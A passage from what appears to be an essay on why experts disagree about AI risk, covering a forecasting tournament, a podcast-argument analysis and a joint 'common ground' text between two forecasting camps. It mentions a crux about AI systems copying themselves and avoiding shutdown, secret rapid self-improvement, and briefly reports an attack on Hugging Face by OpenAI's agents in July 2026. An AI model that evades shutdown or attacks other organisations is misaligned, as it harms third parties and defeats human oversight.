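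The signatories also gave an argument for their label. In a 2025 commentary, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Arnold and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, maintain that the theory's core claims cannot be tested even in principle. The consortium had already conceded part of this point, writing that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly and that theorists could keep the core while revising their claims about the brain.

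But the letter made it riskier for Tononi's side to admit a failed prediction, since their critics could now cite the admission as proof of pseudoscience. They still conceded in print that the predicted synchrony was missing, while dismissing the letter as having "much fervor and little fact". So the agreement seems to have held under some pressure. It did not restrain Lau and the letter's other signatories, who had never agreed to it. A pact between a few AI safety researchers and a few capability sceptics would likewise not restrain anyone who hadn't joined it.

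### Eight weeks on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried the method on AI. In a tournament it held in 2022, specialists and good general forecasters had given very different estimates of the dangers facing humanity. According to its full study, the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement suggested the 11 specialists in the concerned group. The sceptical group consisted of two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video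 calls. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, gives each group's median forecasts.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
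| Chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, though in percentage points the first change was small and the second was negligible. The concerned group's figure was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. The gap remained very large by either measure, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their views.

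Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The groups also agreed about more than the headline figures suggest. Both thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlighted the sceptics' fairly high estimate of the risk over the next thousand years. The two groups disagreed mostly about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from what happened to animals that met a more intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents.

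Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would change their views more than theory had. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

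An invented example shows why the figure is so low. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent. She sees a 50 per cent chance that evaluators will find such a system, and would move to 30 per cent if they did and 20 per cent if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and the chance of the finding at 10 per cent. He would move to 0.55 per cent with the finding and 0.05 per cent without it. The gap between them is 24.9 points, and it would widen to 29.45 with the finding and shrink to 19.95 without it. If the chance of the finding is 30 per cent, halfway between their forecasts, the average gap afterwards is 22.8 points, about 8 per cent smaller than before.

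The finding would make the sceptic more than five times as worried, yet the gap in percentage points would grow. Two people can both update sensibly on the same news and stay far apart, so a measure based on percentage points is a poor guide to whether sceptics respond to evidence.

These participants had less to lose by changing their minds than Hinton, LeCun or Marcus. Most of the sceptics had built their reputations on accurate forecasts rather than on a position about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, *adversarial-collab*, identify participants only by aliases. If fear of their own camp were the main thing keeping people apart, this group should have converged much more than it did. Honest disagreement seems to be enough to sustain a gap of this size, so a public figure's failure to concede is poor evidence of coalition pressure by itself.

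The study cannot rule out pressure. The concerned participants came through the AI safety camp's own networks, and some probably had friends and careers there. Using an alias does not prevent identity-protective reasoning. The study also had no comparison group of committed public figures. A smaller change in that group's views would have suggested pressure, but these participants' views changed so little that there was hardly any room for a smaller change.

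These forecasts date from the months just after GPT-4 appeared. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for. Asking the same people again would show whether they respond as they said they would, though they might first disagree about whether the crux had come true. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that the criteria ranged from copies that restart one another to a system that infiltrates secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

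*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The subtitle is fair, because Killingsworth and Kahneman could look for their answer in existing data, whereas the concerned and sceptical groups disagreed mainly about events decades away.

### Beliefs or values

If most of the dispute over AI came from different values, no agreed test could settle it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this possibility without recruiting participants. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI risk on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast (April 2018 to March 2026) into conclusions and the premises behind them.

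Each premise is a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value. The models paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for where they clashed. They then picked out the basic clashes, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. In 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other.

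Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the basic clashes about extinction, forecasts 26 per cent, and values only 11 per cent, although values were nearly 17 per cent of the premises. In the paper's main example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so people can develop countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

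When people argued about AI companions, they disagreed more about values, such as whether a lonely person who feels better after talking to a chatbot has gained what friendship is supposed to give. The sample was small, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

The method depends heavily on the models' judgement. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is reassuring about the extraction, but deciding which of several clashes is the basic one is harder. The models also had to infer more than 40 per cent of the value premises because speakers left them unstated. Koçak and colleagues point out, however, that the forecasting project, which gave participants weeks to bring out hidden values, also found that the dispute was mainly about causes and forecasts.

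This evidence makes it less likely that people disagree about extinction because they have different values. It does not show whether loyalty affects their beliefs, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Someone who opposes regulation, or who wants to please allies, has good reason to present their case as a forecast. Identity-protective reasoning would affect forecasts and causal claims more than values, because people can more easily be wrong about forecasts and causes without noticing. Podcast guests are also seldom asked what would change their minds.

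### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and at a similar pace, because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology safely. They doubt that AI research carried out by AI will produce superintelligence, since progress also depends on real-world experience, which accumulates slowly.

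The two teams argued in public first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained to their own readers why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

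In July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of points they shared, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The teams published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Much of the text concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

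| Subject | What both teams accepted | What Narayanan and Kapoor kept | What the AI 2027 authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, which will probably not arrive before 2029 | Strong AGI will need long contact with the real world | Strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade |
| Tests | AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | High scores reveal little about whether AI can do a job | Some tests are important evidence of how close automated AI research is |
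| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Other means of control will help manage the effects | Other means will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
| Self-improvement | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic | Real-world limits could hold it back | It could produce an explosion of new abilities |

Narayanan and Kapoor made the biggest concession by accepting that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. This nearly meets Kahneman's requirement to name in advance a result that would count against one's own theory. The concession concerns their central claim, and their readers would presumably rather not hear it. However, the definition of strong AGI is so demanding that AI could transform a great many professions without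 meeting it.

The AI 2027 team, known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, granted that the world would probably look "basically like it does today" in early 2029. This was an awkward concession, and they said they agreed "only barely". Their three median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They did not name a result that would show their view had failed. In the comments, a reader asked both sides what evidence from the next two or three years would change their minds most, but the text does not include an answer.

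Concessions are easier to make in a joint text than alone, because the opponent also concedes something. A stricter test is whether people repeat them to their own supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo partly met this test by recommending the joint text to his readers, but his note only announced common ground and did not say what he had conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted in their own post that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself. It is unclear whether they have said so again since Anthropic's research began to speed up in 2026.

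The AI 2027 team has moved away from one of the shared forecasts, that the world would look much the same in early 2029. New measurements prompted the team to forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the shared forecast.

The teams' shared forecasts can also be checked against later events. They thought AI might master even the third ARC test by 2027 or 2028, and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so by November 2026, with a favourable set-up. But they also agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Less than a year after they agreed on this, the Fields medallists conceded that AI could solve major open problems in mathematics. It is debatable whether mathematics counts as science and how independent the systems were. Still, the forecast looks too cautious even though both teams signed it,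 so agreement between opponents may just reflect a shared mistake.

The teams said they were working together on measurements that would show early which of their two futures is coming. It is unclear whether they have published any. The workshop and the forecasting project both suggest that finding such measurements will be difficult, because the next few years can't settle a dispute between people who expect much the same from them.

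### Who takes part, and what the wording hides

One objection to these projects is that only agreeable people join them. The joint text grew out of conversations at conferences that members of both teams chose to attend. Neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky was a co-author, and someone who calls his opponents deluded is unlikely to spend months editing a document with them. Failed attempts are also easy to miss. Kahneman's rules allow the arbiter to publish when one side withdraws, but a collaboration that breaks down before anyone appoints an arbiter produces no paper.

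The objection weakens the joint text as evidence about the camps, since the people who wrote it may face less pressure than most or mind it less. It has less force against the forecasting project, which chose people because they disagreed and found that their views barely changed. If agreeable people who volunteer to listen for eight weeks still end up far apart, more stubborn people would probably come no closer to agreement.

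A more serious problem is that the joint text's wording can hide disagreement. Both sides "believe it is possible" that AI will master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but one person might mean a 90 per cent chance and another 20 per cent. They agree that AI will be "at least" as big a deal as the internet, though one side expects something vastly bigger. They all say that alignment is unsolved, but one team thinks solving it would be helpful and the other thinks humanity's survival may depend on it.

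To their credit, they disclose several of these differences under the points they agree on, so a careful reader isn't misled, though someone who reads only the eleven headings might be. Each co-author could have privately written down a probability for every shared forecast before the group settled on its wording, and the group could have published the numbers beside the text. If the numbers were close, the agreement would be real. If they ranged from 20 to 90 per cent, the teams would have found one of the near-term disagreements they had spent two days looking for.
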